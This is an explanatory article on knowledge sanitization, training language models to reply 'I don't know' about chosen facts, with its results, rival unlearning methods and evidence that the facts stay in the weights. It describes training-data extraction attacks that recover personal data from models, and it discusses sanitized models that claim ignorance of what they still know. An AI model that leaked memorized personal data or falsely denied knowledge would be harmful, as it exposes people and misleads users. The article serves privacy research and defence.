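# Knowledge sanitization: fine-tuning language models to answer "I don't know" about sensitive facts

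## What is knowledge sanitization, and how is a model trained to do it?

Knowledge sanitization fine-tunes a large language model to answer questions about chosen facts with a fixed harmless phrase, usually "I don't know", and to answer other questions as before. Fine-tuning means further training a finished model on a small set of examples made for the purpose. Ishibashi and Shimodaira, at Kyoto University, proposed the method in *Knowledge Sanitization of Large Language Models* (2023) to protect personal and confidential information. It is an early form of what is now called refusal tuning, a family of methods that train a model to decline particular questions.

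### Why models give away personal data

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Much of that text comes from the web, where names often appear next to phone numbers. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, estimate that the Pile, a public collection of training text, contains about 12.6 million email addresses. Because training rewards a model for predicting each page exactly, it rewards memorizing the addresses as well as learning the grammar.

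Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that an attacker can recover training text from GPT-2, an OpenAI model of 1.5 billion parameters. For some years, many researchers had assumed that memorization did little harm in practice, because a model that passes over a huge text only a few times has little chance to memorize any one page. The team generated a large quantity of text from GPT-2 and picked out 1,800 samples, looking for those that GPT-2 rated as far more likely than a reference model did. More than 600 were word-for-word training text, including one that gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. The attack needed only the ability to query the model, and it recovered some strings that occurred in a single training document.

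Much newer models still leak personal data. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) prompted seven models with the 200 tokens that come before an email address or phone number in the Pile, and counted a leak only when the model continued with exactly the right one. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that was one of the two Ishibashi and Shimodaira used in their 2023 experiments, produced 726 of 4,695 email addresses and 495 of 3,000 phone numbers, around 16 percent of each. Qwen2.5 7B produced 328 email addresses and 285 phone numbers. Translating the prompt did not reliably stop the leak. Llama 3.2 3B produced 329 email addresses when prompted in English and 195 when prompted with the same passages in French.

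These figures are for an attacker who already has the original surrounding text. When Nazare and colleagues reworded the English passages, the yield of email addresses fell to between a quarter and a third. Some of the remaining recoveries may be guesses. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three multilingual models in 32 languages and found that nearly all exact recoveries came from prompts that already contained most of the answer, such as the name from which an email address is built, or a fax number one digit away from the phone number. Without those prompts, recovery fell close to zero. Their models leaked little to begin with (the largest returned about 1 percent of the email addresses), so the result does not carry over directly to GPT-J. Still, a raw count of leaks overstates what a model has memorized, which matters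 to a developer trying to remove a phone number from the model, even if it may not matter to the person whose number is revealed.

Ishibashi and Shimodaira expected the risk to grow with model size, and later measurements support this. Subramani and colleagues tested the Pythia models, which were also trained on the Pile, on 483 hand-checked items of personal information. The 160-million-parameter model repeated 2.7 percent of the items exactly, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model repeated 13.6 percent. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) also found that extraction rises with model size and with the number of times an item occurs in the training data.

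### From a false address to a refusal

A developer can remove personal data from the text before training, or train with differential privacy, a technique that puts a mathematical limit on how much any single record can influence the model. But if somebody asks for an address to be removed from a model that already exists, the developer would have to train the model again to use either method. Machine unlearning avoids this retraining by trying to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Ishibashi and Shimodaira started from a version by Joel Jang and colleagues, which fine-tunes the model to lower the probability of the sensitive answer instead of raising it.

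Their complaint is that unlearning can lead a model to invent an answer. Suppose that a model answers the question "What is John Smith's address?" with "1234 Oak Street". After unlearning, it may answer "9876 Main Street". This no longer reveals the real address, but the user can't tell that the new one is false. Reverse fine-tuning lowers the probability of one string of words without specifying a replacement, so other plausible answers become more likely, and for a question about an address these are usually other addresses. If somebody lives at 9876 Main Street, the false answer could itself do harm.

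Ishibashi and Shimodaira base their alternative on document redaction, in which an official blacks out sensitive passages so that the rest can circulate. Readers of a redacted page can see that information is missing. Similarly, a language model can replace sensitive information with a reply fixed in advance. If asked for John Smith's address, it could answer "[Address]", "[Private]" or "I don't know". Ishibashi and Shimodaira used "I don't know" in their main experiments.

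### The three data sets and the loss

The method treats a piece of knowledge as a prompt paired with the model's continuation, such as "What is John Smith's address?" and "1234 Oak Street." It uses three collections of these pairs.

The forget set, K_F, holds the questions whose answers the model should stop giving, each with its true answer. The sanitization set, K_S, holds the same questions with every answer replaced by the sanitization phrase, so the John Smith question is now paired with "I don't know". The retain set, K_R, holds questions about other things with their correct answers. Training uses a mix of K_S and K_R. K_F is used only to build K_S, so the model is never trained to give the sensitive answers. Whoever prepares the data must still know those answers to find the questions that lead to them.

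The model then trains on the mixture with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, the same quantity that language models minimize when they first learn from text. For a sequence of T tokens it is

L(θ) = − Σ log f_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), summed over t = 1, …, T.

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and f_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) is the probability the model assigns to the token x_t given all the tokens before it. A token assigned a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6 to the loss, and one assigned 0.9 adds about 0.1. Training adjusts θ to reduce the total loss, which means raising the probability of the tokens in the data. Each sequence is a question followed by an answer, which is "I don't know" for pairs from K_S and the true answer for pairs from K_R.

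The address "1234 Oak Street" does not appear in this formula. It becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all possible continuations add up to one, so raising the probability of "I don't know" leaves less for the others. Reverse fine-tuning also takes probability away from the secret, but sanitization determines where that probability goes.

K_S alone would not be enough. Every example in it ends in "I don't know", so the easiest way for a model to fit the data is to give that reply to every question. Nothing in K_S penalizes the reply when the question is about the capital of France. Ishibashi and Shimodaira foresaw this, and when they trained on K_S alone, the model did stop correctly answering questions it was supposed to keep answering. Adding K_R penalizes indiscriminate refusal, because the loss rises when the model puts its probability on "I don't know" instead of the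 answer to a retained question. To do well on the mixture, the model has to distinguish the two groups of questions.

### Which weights change

Ishibashi and Shimodaira train only the model's MLP layers, also known as feed-forward layers. The model is a transformer, a stack of layers that each have two main parts. The attention part carries information from one position in the text to another, and the MLP part then processes each position separately by multiplying it with large matrices of weights. Earlier research had linked the MLP layers to the storage of facts. Damai Dai and colleagues traced relational facts to them, and Kevin Meng and colleagues altered individual facts by editing their weights. Ishibashi and Shimodaira reasoned that a method for changing what a model knows should act where that knowledge is stored.

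They also keep the training cheap with LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. LoRA freezes the original weight matrix W0 and learns a correction that is added to it. For an input v, the output h of the matrix becomes

h = W0 v + BA v.

If W0 has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The product BA has the same dimensions as W0, but the rank r is small, so B and A together contain far fewer weights than W0. Ishibashi and Shimodaira set r to 8.

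The experiments use Meta's LLaMA-7B alongside GPT-J. In LLaMA-7B, an MLP matrix measures 4,096 by 11,008 and so has 45,088,768 weights. At rank 8, B has 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 weights and A has 8 × 11,008 = 88,064, for a total of 120,832, or about 0.27 percent of the original matrix. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers with three such matrices in each, so correcting all 96 takes about 11.6 million trainable weights, in a model of about 6.7 billion. A rank-8 correction can shift a matrix's output in only eight independent directions. That is a tight limit if the model has to learn a new subject, but perhaps not if it only has to answer certain questions with "I don't know." Because W0 never changes, anyone who has the correction as a separate file can remove it and recover the original model.

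### Building the data from trivia questions

Ishibashi and Shimodaira treated some of the answers in TriviaQA, a public collection of about 95,000 general-knowledge questions with answers, as secrets, instead of using people's real addresses. The model had to answer from memory, with no documents to consult. Each prompt began with an instruction to answer the questions, followed by the question and a blank for the answer.

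To build K_F, they listed all the distinct answers in the training portion of TriviaQA and drew five at random. For each of the five, they drew 16 questions with that answer, for a total of 80 pairs. They used the same number of questions for each answer so that no single answer would dominate the results.

One of the paper's sample questions is "Who wrote the poem 'If'?", and the answer is Rudyard Kipling. Suppose that Kipling is one of the five answers and this is one of his 16 questions. K_F pairs the question with Kipling's name. K_S pairs it with "I don't know", along with the 15 other Kipling questions and the 64 questions for the other four answers. For K_R, Ishibashi and Shimodaira removed every question with one of the five answers from TriviaQA and drew at random from the rest. They wanted a 15 to 85 ratio of forget to retain pairs, so the 80 forget pairs required 453 retain pairs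 (80 × 85/15, rounded down).

| Set | Pairs | Question | Continuation | Used in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K_F | 80 | leads to one of the five chosen answers | the true answer | no, only to build K_S |
| K_S | 80 | the same as in K_F | "I don't know." | yes |
| K_R | 453 | leads to any other answer | the true answer | yes |

The model thus trains on 533 pairs. Training adjusts the LoRA correction until the model responds "I don't know" to "Who wrote the poem 'If'?" but still gives the answers to the 453 other questions.

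The method therefore tries to withhold an answer, whichever question leads to it. Ishibashi and Shimodaira selected their test questions in the same way from a separate portion of TriviaQA, so the five answers are the same but the questions are new. A model that had only learned to refuse the 80 training questions would fail this test, because it would still name Kipling when asked who created Mowgli. To pass, it has to refuse questions it never saw in training, and these are sure to share only the answer with the 16 training questions for that answer. Protecting privacy requires the same ability, since nobody can list in advance all the ways of asking where John Smith lives.

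Trivia is an imperfect stand-in for private data, however. Kipling's name appears in many documents and is the answer to many different questions, so 16 such questions were easy to find. A private phone number may appear on a single web page and answer only one question, so a developer who wanted to withhold it would have to write most of the training questions by hand.

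## How well did it work in the authors' own tests?

Sanitization cut LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 74.0 percent to 7.0 percent on questions whose answers it was meant to withhold. Its accuracy on other trivia questions fell only from 49.9 percent to 49.8 percent. Ishibashi and Shimodaira report these figures in the March 2024 revision of their September 2023 paper. The results for GPT-J are weaker. Sanitization's large lead over rival methods also depends partly on how those methods were applied and scored.

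### The test and the rival methods

Ishibashi and Shimodaira cut each model's output at the first line break, or at a final full stop or comma, and counted what remained as correct only if it exactly matched an entry on a list of accepted answers. A correct answer inside a longer sentence counts as wrong. Forget accuracy, the share of correct answers to questions about the withheld facts, should fall. Retain accuracy, the share for other questions, should stay the same. The 2024 figures average five runs, each with its own five withheld answers, for 25 in total.

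Negative gradient, one of the three rival methods, is the unlearning method that sanitization started from. It maximizes the cross-entropy loss on the forget set K_F. Jang, Yoon and colleagues introduced it in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022). The loss has no upper limit, because a probability can always get closer to zero, so somebody has to decide when to stop. Jang and colleagues stop once the model predicts the target passages no better than it predicts passages it has never seen.

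The negative task vector comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. It starts by fine-tuning the model to be good at the very thing it should forget, in this case answering the questions in K_F. The difference between the new weights and the old ones,

τ = θ_ft − θ,

is the direction in which the weights move as the model gets better at the task. Subtracting that difference from the original weights, which gives θ − τ, should make the model worse at it. With LoRA, τ is simply the learned correction BA for each matrix.

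ROME, short for rank-one model editing, rewrites a fact inside a single MLP matrix. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat such a matrix W as a lookup table. It turns a key, a vector that stands for a subject such as the Space Needle, into a value, a vector that leads the model to produce "Seattle". To change the fact, they compute the key k* at the last token of the subject's name, search for a value v* that makes the desired answer likely, and set

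Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ.

Here C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text, and Λ is a vector proportional to v* − Wk*, the gap between the desired value and the current one. The new matrix maps the key k* to v* and changes the values of other keys as little as possible. Ishibashi and Shimodaira used ROME to set "I don't know" as the new answer.

### Sanitization against its rivals

The table gives the 2024 results for LLaMA-7B, in percent. In the last two columns, an answer counts if it appears anywhere in the model's full output.

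| Method | Forget, exact match | Retain, exact match | Forget, anywhere in output | Retain, anywhere in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative gradient | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Negative task vector | 0.0 | 0.0 | 65.9 | 42.6 |
| ROME | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.4 | 3.0 |
| Sanitization | 7.0 | 49.8 | 8.2 | 52.0 |

By exact match, all three rival methods stopped LLaMA from answering any question, not just the forget questions. Part of sanitization's lead comes from training on the retain set K_R, which the rivals do not use. When Ishibashi and Shimodaira left K_R out, sanitization's retain accuracy dropped to 11.8 percent, which is still above the rivals' zero but removes most of the lead. They did not test negative gradient with K_R mixed in, which would have been a closer comparison.

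The competing methods were also tested under conditions their inventors had avoided. Jang and colleagues found that a model could forget up to 32 passages at once with little harm, but that forgetting 128 at once did a lot of damage at every model size they tried. They got around this by splitting the 128 passages into four batches. The sanitization test had 80 question-answer pairs to forget. Ilharco and colleagues multiply τ by a scaling factor that they tune on held-out data, whereas the formula in the sanitization paper subtracts all of τ. In Ilharco and colleagues' own test on GPT-2 Large, the tuned method reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8 percent to 0.8 percent and left the model almost as good at predicting ordinary text.

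Meng and colleagues designed ROME to change one fact about one subject. The sanitization test instead used the template around each question as the subject. Forget and retain questions share that template, so all of them may have matched the key for the edit. This would explain why LLaMA, after the ROME edit, replied "I don't know" to 82.0 percent of the forget questions and 82.6 percent of the retain questions. The comparison shows that sanitization beats these particular setups, but it is much weaker evidence about how the rival methods would perform with careful tuning.

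The results also depend on the scoring rule, most of all for the negative task vector. Its forget accuracy was zero by exact match, but about two thirds of its full outputs contained the answer it should have withheld. Fine-tuning on K_F teaches a model both the five answers and the habit of replying with a bare answer, so the subtraction may have removed the habit and left most of the knowledge. The full output is the better measure for privacy, since someone looking for John Smith's address can read past the first line break. Sanitization still does well by that measure. The forget answer appeared in 8.2 percent of full outputs, only slightly more than the 7.0 percent by exact match.

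### Side effects on other abilities

Ishibashi and Shimodaira also checked whether sanitization damages a model's general abilities. One of their measures was perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token of ordinary text. A perplexity of 5 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, negative gradient raised LLaMA's perplexity to 6.80. The other models in the comparison, including the original and the sanitized one, scored between 5.04 and 5.10.

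A perplexity near 5 is only partly reassuring, because the task-vector model also scored near 5 but got no trivia question right by exact match. Jang and colleagues had already warned that perplexity may be a poor guide to a model's abilities after unlearning.

The paper's seven multiple-choice benchmarks, which cover common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension, have a similar weakness. Good scores on them cannot show that a model still answers open questions, though a bad score is a warning sign. In the 2023 version, LLaMA after negative gradient scored 0.0 percent on the retain questions but 72.1 percent on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The original model scored 73.1 percent on BoolQ, and sanitized LLaMA scored 71.7. Ishibashi and Shimodaira point out that choosing from a list may be easier than producing an answer.

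In the 2024 version, sanitization lowered GPT-J's score by about 10 points on BoolQ and about 6 on ARC-easy, a set of school science questions. The BoolQ drop is large, given that guessing gets about half the answers right. Ishibashi and Shimodaira describe performance on these benchmarks as nearly the same before and after sanitization, which fits LLaMA's results but not GPT-J's.

GPT-J is also a poor subject for an experiment on forgetting because it answered only 18.2 percent of the forget questions correctly before any fine-tuning. Sanitization lowered this to 6.5 percent in one of the paper's tables and 5.6 percent in another. Either way, GPT-J kept about a third of its original accuracy on these questions, compared with less than a tenth for LLaMA.

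### Refusals and invented answers

Ishibashi and Shimodaira preferred sanitization to unlearning because it was meant to avoid made-up answers. Accuracy alone does not distinguish these from refusals, so they sorted the outputs into correct answers, the sanitization phrase, and everything else. The figures below are percentages from the 2024 version.

| Model | Questions | Correct | "I don't know" | Other |
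|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, original | forget | 74.0 | 0.0 | 26.0 |
| LLaMA, sanitized | forget | 7.0 | 74.3 | 18.7 |
| LLaMA, original | retain | 49.9 | 0.0 | 50.1 |
| LLaMA, sanitized | retain | 49.8 | 10.2 | 40.0 |
| GPT-J, original | forget | 18.2 | 0.0 | 81.8 |
| GPT-J, sanitized | forget | 5.6 | 75.4 | 19.0 |
| GPT-J, original | retain | 17.3 | 0.0 | 82.7 |
| GPT-J, sanitized | retain | 20.7 | 10.6 | 68.8 |

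Sanitized LLaMA refused about three quarters of the new forget questions, so it had learned to refuse questions beyond the 80 it trained on. But 18.7 percent of its replies were neither the correct answer nor "I don't know." Some of these may be blank or garbled, and the rest are false answers like "9876 Main Street." The original model gave a wrong answer to 26.0 percent of the same questions, so sanitization made invented answers less common but didn't eliminate them.

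Sanitized LLaMA replied "I don't know" to about one in ten of the retain questions, which it was not meant to refuse. The share of correct answers stayed level while the share of other answers fell by 10.1 points, so on balance these refusals replaced wrong answers.

Sanitization may still have made LLaMA refuse a few percent of the questions it could otherwise have answered, with gains from learning the answer format offsetting the loss. In the 2023 version, ordinary fine-tuning on TriviaQA with the true answers raised LLaMA's retain accuracy to 54.5 percent, probably because it taught the model the expected short format. Sanitization also trains on true answers in that format but shows no such gain.

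### Two versions of the results

Forget accuracy for sanitized LLaMA was exactly zero in the 2023 version of the paper but 7.0 percent in the 2024 version. Retain accuracy without K_R also changed, from 0.0 to 11.8 percent. The 2024 figures should take precedence because they are averages over five runs, which are better evidence than a single result.

The revision is incomplete, though. Its text still gives a refusal rate of about 80 percent, close to the 80.4 percent reported in 2023, while the new table gives 74.3 percent. The original LLaMA's scores are identical to the decimal in both versions, which would be unlikely if the 2024 averages came entirely from new questions. Most importantly, the appendix tables on the amount of retain data and on alternative phrases still match the 2023 results.

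Ishibashi and Shimodaira varied the share of retain data (K_R) in the mixture while keeping the 80 refusal examples fixed. The results for LLaMA, in percent, were as follows:

| Share of K_R | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 50 | 24.6 | 2.0 |
| 75 | 28.0 | 10.0 |
| 85 | 49.8 | 0.0 |
| 95 | 54.3 | 20.0 |

Retain accuracy rises steadily with the share of K_R, as expected. Forget accuracy falls from 10 percent to zero when that share is 85 percent, then rises to 20 percent. Replacing the zero with the later average of 7.0 percent removes most of the apparent advantage of the 85 percent setting. There is still a trade-off, since a large share of ordinary questions starts to weaken the refusals, but the table doesn't show precisely which ratio is best.

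One table compares "I don't know" with three longer refusals. All four reduced accuracy on the forget questions to zero, and the models gave the phrase they were trained on for 74 to 85 percent of those questions. Accuracy on the retain questions was 49.8 percent with "I don't know", 45.3 percent with "I cannot provide an answer", and 41 to 42 percent with two phrases about lacking knowledge. Models trained on the longer phrases did not refuse more of the retain questions, so over-refusal cannot explain their lower accuracy.

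The differences in refusal rate are too small to rank the phrases. The forget percentages for the four models are all consistent with a test of 46 questions (80.4 percent is 37 of 46), so a single question changes the rate by about two percentage points. The table suggests that the method works with more than one phrase, although its four zeros are probably as optimistic as the zero in the 2023 headline result.

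The 2023 version also tested the choice to train only the MLP layers. With LoRA on the attention layers alone, LLaMA still answered 43.5 percent of the forget questions, and retain accuracy was 50.4 percent. Training both kinds of layer brought forget accuracy to zero but cut retain accuracy to 39.8 percent. The gap of more than 40 points in forget accuracy between attention-only and MLP-only training is too large to be explained by a few questions, but it doesn't necessarily mean that facts are stored in the MLP layers. The attention version adapted two matrices per layer, giving it about 4.2 million trainable weights at rank 8, against 11.6 million for the MLP version. The gap may therefore reflect the number of trainable weights as well as their location.

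All of these results concern public trivia and two small models, GPT-J from 2021 and LLaMA-7B from 2023. For larger models, the closest evidence is for a related method, refusal tuning with LoRA. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026), an unlearning benchmark, finds that this method best balances suppressing target facts with preserving neighboring ones. Across the LoRA methods in that benchmark, models with 32 billion parameters forgot slightly less than smaller ones, by at most 2.76 percentage points.

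## Does the model forget, or does it only decline to answer?

Sanitization trains a model to decline to answer, and nothing in its loss requires the model to forget. Some forgetting could still occur as a side effect, but the evidence, most of it from closely related methods, suggests that much of the knowledge stays in the weights.

### The retrained model as a standard

Researchers usually judge machine unlearning against a model trained again from scratch without the data in question. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods, write p* for the output distribution of that retrained model and p_u for the distribution of the unlearned one. The task is then to find

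p_u = argmin D(p, p*),

where D measures the distance between two distributions, and the minimum runs over every distribution p that a given method can produce. *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024) traces the idea to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang. It separates exact unlearning, which must match the retrained model perfectly, from approximate unlearning, which only has to come close.

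Retraining a large model for every test would take too much compute, so Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used fine-tuning for the comparison instead in *TOFU*. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned a model on all of them. A second copy, fine-tuned without the authors the first should forget, stands in for the retrained model.

Sanitization instead trains a model to say "I don't know", which a model retrained without the sensitive facts might not do. In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) questioned such a retrained model about authors left out of its training data. It made up plausible details, and GPT-4o classed its answers to 74 percent of the questions as hallucinations. *LUNAR* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that was trained without a certain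 contract and dated it to 2002 instead of 1998. Successful unlearning may therefore produce replies like "9876 Main Street", the kind that Ishibashi and Shimodaira hold against unlearning.

Maini and colleagues also tested a close relative of sanitization. It trains on retained questions with their true answers and on forget questions with one of 100 versions of "I do not know the answer". Their test ignores the model's reply and compares the probabilities of different answers. For each question they compute

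R = (average probability of five false answers) / (probability of a reworded true answer),

after adjusting for length. A model with no knowledge of an author should find true and false answers about equally likely, while a low R means that it favors the truth. A statistical test then estimates how often two models with the same underlying distribution of R would differ as much as the unlearned model and the stand-in do. With two authors to forget, neither the "I do not know" method nor any of the three others reached the usual threshold of 0.05, even after ten passes through the data. Two authors supply only 40 questions, so the differences must have been large. Real data would probably be harder still, because facts from a short round of fine-tuning are easier to isolate than facts from a model's original training, as Ren and colleagues point out.

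### What each loss leaves open

For a question x with the true answer y and the sanitization phrase s, the two objectives are:

- Reverse fine-tuning: minimize log p(y | x)
- Sanitization: minimize −log p(s | x)

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, trace the invented answers that follow reverse fine-tuning to the way a model computes probabilities. The model gives each token in its vocabulary a score z, and the token's probability is exp(z) divided by the sum of exp(z) over the whole vocabulary. Training can lower a token's probability by raising the scores of any other tokens, so the result may even be gibberish. Sanitization does better here because its replies are predictable and readable.

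The second formula doesn't determine how probable the secret remains after training. Suppose a model gives John Smith's real address a probability of 80 percent, all other addresses 19 percent, and "I don't know" 1 percent. Training then raises "I don't know" to 90 percent. The loss is the same whether the remaining 10 percent splits in the old proportions, with about 8 for the real address and 2 for the others, or goes entirely to the other addresses.

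In practice, the model seems to retain the old answer. Yuan and colleagues found that "I don't know" training on the TOFU authors had little effect on the probability of the original answers. Their measure averages the probability of each token in the answer, given the correct tokens before it. This suggests that the trained model is more likely to begin with a refusal, but once "1234" is in place, "Oak Street" may be as likely as it was before training.

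Yuan and colleagues also propose training the model to spread its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary for the forget set, as an untrained network would. This defines what replaces the secret without directly penalizing the old answer or prescribing a new one, but a model that gives every token equal probability can't produce a coherent reply.

Ren and colleagues classify reverse fine-tuning as an attempt to remove knowledge and "I don't know" training as a way to suppress it, but they argue that both end up suppressing it. In one experiment they describe, the internal activations for questions the model was trained to forget moved away from those for retained questions and for questions it had never seen. If the model had forgotten the data, its activations for the first group should have resembled those for the unseen questions.

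The survey goes further and claims that no method using LoRA can truly erase knowledge, because LoRA freezes the original weights. This is right as long as the correction BA is stored separately. But a developer can also merge it into the model, replacing W0 with W0 + BA, and ROME rewrites facts with a rank-one change. Erasure with LoRA is therefore possible in principle, though the sanitization loss does not require it.

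### Recognizing what to refuse

Sanitized LLaMA's refusals of new questions also suggest that the knowledge survives. If training had cut the link between Mowgli and Kipling, nothing would lead the model to treat "Who created Mowgli?" differently from a question about the creator of Sherlock Holmes. To refuse the first and answer the second, it must connect Mowgli to Kipling, or at least to something associated with Kipling, before it declines.

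A simpler explanation is that the model may have learned to refuse questions containing certain topic words, without working out the answer. Sixteen questions about Kipling will probably mention India, poems and jungle animals. This possibility weakens the argument, but it doesn't point to forgetting either, because a model that reacts to topic words can still retain the fact.

Some questions could help distinguish a model that reacts to particular words from one that detects a connection to the sanitized subject. "Which English writer takes his first name from a lake in Staffordshire?" leads to Kipling without the usual words, while "Who wrote *A Passage to India*?" contains a suspicious word but leads to E. M. Forster. Ishibashi and Shimodaira give a few similar examples from a model sanitized against questions about Julius Caesar. It replied with a question mark when the prompt described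 Cleopatra partly by her relationships with "two powerful Romans", but it named her when the description left the Romans out. It also named Agrippina as the last wife of the emperor Claudius, so a connection to Rome wasn't enough to stop it from answering. This pattern fits a model that detects a connection to Caesar better than one that reacts to the word "Roman". A handful of prompts can't settle which explanation is right, but they do show that Cleopatra's name was still in the model.

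### An answer computed and then suppressed

Researchers can also look for the answer inside a model that declines to give it. Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024) did this in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, for a method they call in-context knowledge unlearning. The user puts the word to forget between two special markers in the prompt. If the marked word is "Paris" and the user asks where the Eiffel Tower is, the model should reply "forgot". If the marked word is "Japan", it should answer "Paris". Fine-tuning raises the probability of "forgot" when the marked word matches the question, and of the true answer otherwise.

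Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned on questions about real authors. On new questions about the same subject, it replied "forgot" to 85.0 percent of those it should refuse and correctly answered 80.0 percent of the others. On questions about general world knowledge, it replied "forgot" to 92.3 percent of those it should refuse and correctly answered 42.7 percent of the others.

Takashiro and colleagues then used the logit lens, a technique that reads a model's intermediate activations as predictions of the next word. Normally, only the activations after the last layer become probabilities, by way of an output matrix W_u. The lens applies the same step to the activations h_l after any layer l:

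lens(h_l) = softmax(LN(h_l) W_u).

LN is a rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For the Eiffel Tower question, the lens showed "Paris" near the end of the prompt, whether the marked word was "Paris" or "Japan". "Forgot" replaced "Paris" only in the final layer, at the last token before the reply. Takashiro and colleagues conclude that the models "pretend to forget".

The evidence that the model forgets is not conclusive. When "Paris" is the marked word, it already appears in the prompt, so the lens may be picking up a copy of it instead of a memory. A second measurement, of how often the answer was the top prediction across the layers, gave mixed results. Llama 2 7B with LoRA scored 0.14 on world facts but only 0.03 on the authors. A version with only its last layer trained scored 0.00 on both, which Takashiro and colleagues read as more aggressive forgetting.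 But training only the last layer leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so they cannot have lost any knowledge, and a low score therefore does not prove that the knowledge is gone.

Their method also requires the model to keep the fact, because it must answer "Paris" again when the marked word changes. A sanitized model doesn't have to keep the fact, since it withholds the same answers every time. But the sanitization loss doesn't penalize keeping it, and the two methods train a fixed reply in much the same way. Late suppression is therefore a reasonable guess for sanitization too, and applying the logit lens to a sanitized model could test it.

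### Later methods that build on refusal

Some later researchers still train models to refuse, but try to stop the refusals from spreading to other questions. Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to claim ignorance of 20 real people, used 20 others as the retain set, and then asked about another 20. With an ordinary loss on the retained answers, as in sanitization, the model's usefulness on this last group fell from 0.61 to 0.00 on a scale from zero to one. Sanitization's own tests were easier because the retain questions were random trivia and outnumbered the refusals by more than five to one, whereas Yuan and colleagues used two sets of equal size, both about real people.

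Their remedy is an answer-preservation loss, which compares the probabilities of the true answer y and a refusal s for each retained question:

L = −(1/β) log σ(−β log [p(s | x) / p(y | x)]).

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and β is a setting. The strength of the correction is 1/(1 + [p(y | x)/p(s | x)]^β). With β = 1, this is 0.01 when the true answer is 99 times as likely as the refusal, and 0.5 when the two are equally likely. Training therefore corrects more strongly as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the true answer. The new loss kept usefulness at 0.53 and left the forgetting score at 0.82. Accuracy on TriviaQA still fell from 51.1 to 33.6 percent, so the protection did not extend to more distant questions.

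LUNAR does without a fixed phrase. Shen and colleagues collect questions that a model already declines, such as one about the capital of a country with a nonsense name, and compute the vector

r = (average activation on declined questions) − (average activation on forget questions).

LUNAR then trains a single MLP matrix so that the activations for forget questions shift by r while those for retained questions stay the same. When asked for the date of a forgotten contract, the model replied that it could not determine the date and named the two companies involved. On PISTOL, a benchmark with invented contracts, LUNAR improved a combined score for forgetting and retention by a factor of 2.9 to 11.7, depending on the model. Ren and colleagues class LUNAR as suppression because it steers the model toward a reply it could already give.

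Distinguishable Deletion attempts to erase the knowledge and then adds a refusal on top. Yang and colleagues work with a quantity called free energy,

E = −T log Σ exp(z_v / T),

where the sum runs over the scores z_v of all tokens v, and T is a setting. High scores make E low, which they take as a sign that the model has a confident answer. Training pushes E up for forget questions and holds it down for retained ones. Later, if the energy of a response exceeds a threshold, the system replaces the response with a refusal. With 20 TOFU authors to forget, Llama 3.1 8B reached an erasure score of 9.55, compared with 7.34 for the best rival that changes the weights. Its retention score was 7.43, against 7.46 before unlearning.

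Energy alone is weak evidence of erasure, however. Subtracting the same number from every z_v raises E by that number but leaves every probability unchanged, so a model could have high energy and still reveal the secret. The erasure score is better evidence because it measures the model's outputs and the probabilities of its answers.

### Is "I don't know" an honest reply?

If the fact is still in the weights, "I don't know" is misleading. A user will think the model has no record of John Smith's address, and so will John Smith if he is checking whether the company has dealt with his complaint. "I cannot provide an answer" is true whether or not the fact is still in the weights. It is also closer to redaction, which leaves a visible gap. Ishibashi and Shimodaira preferred "I don't know" because it did better on the retain questions, but the difference was less than five points, which is a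 small loss for a more accurate reply.

The franker phrase has a privacy drawback because an attacker can learn from it which facts are worth pursuing. "I don't know" conceals this only if the model also says it when it lacks an answer, which the original LLaMA never did in the trivia tests. The phrase is therefore a hint that a sanitized LLaMA was trained to refuse, but an imperfect one, because the model also gives that reply to about a tenth of the questions about knowledge it was meant to retain.

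Training a model to claim ignorance of things it knows might also make its other expressions of uncertainty less reliable. *Don't Make It Up*, a workshop paper, reports that conventional fine-tuning on new facts can damage a model's ability to express uncertainty faithfully. This supports the worry only indirectly, because the paper is about adding facts.

### Suppression and the right to erasure

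Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law, gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain cases, such as when they withdraw consent. Ren and colleagues, who are computer scientists rather than regulators, suggest that complying with such laws may require strong guarantees of removal, while suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge.

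The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, addressed in its Opinion 28/2024 when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous and so falls outside the GDPR. The likelihood of extracting personal data directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining them through queries must both be insignificant, taking into account all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. A refusal alone does little to meet this test. If a reworded question or an inspection of the weights can recover an address that the model declined to give, the model still holds personal data, and its developer would find it hard to argue that the data had been erased.

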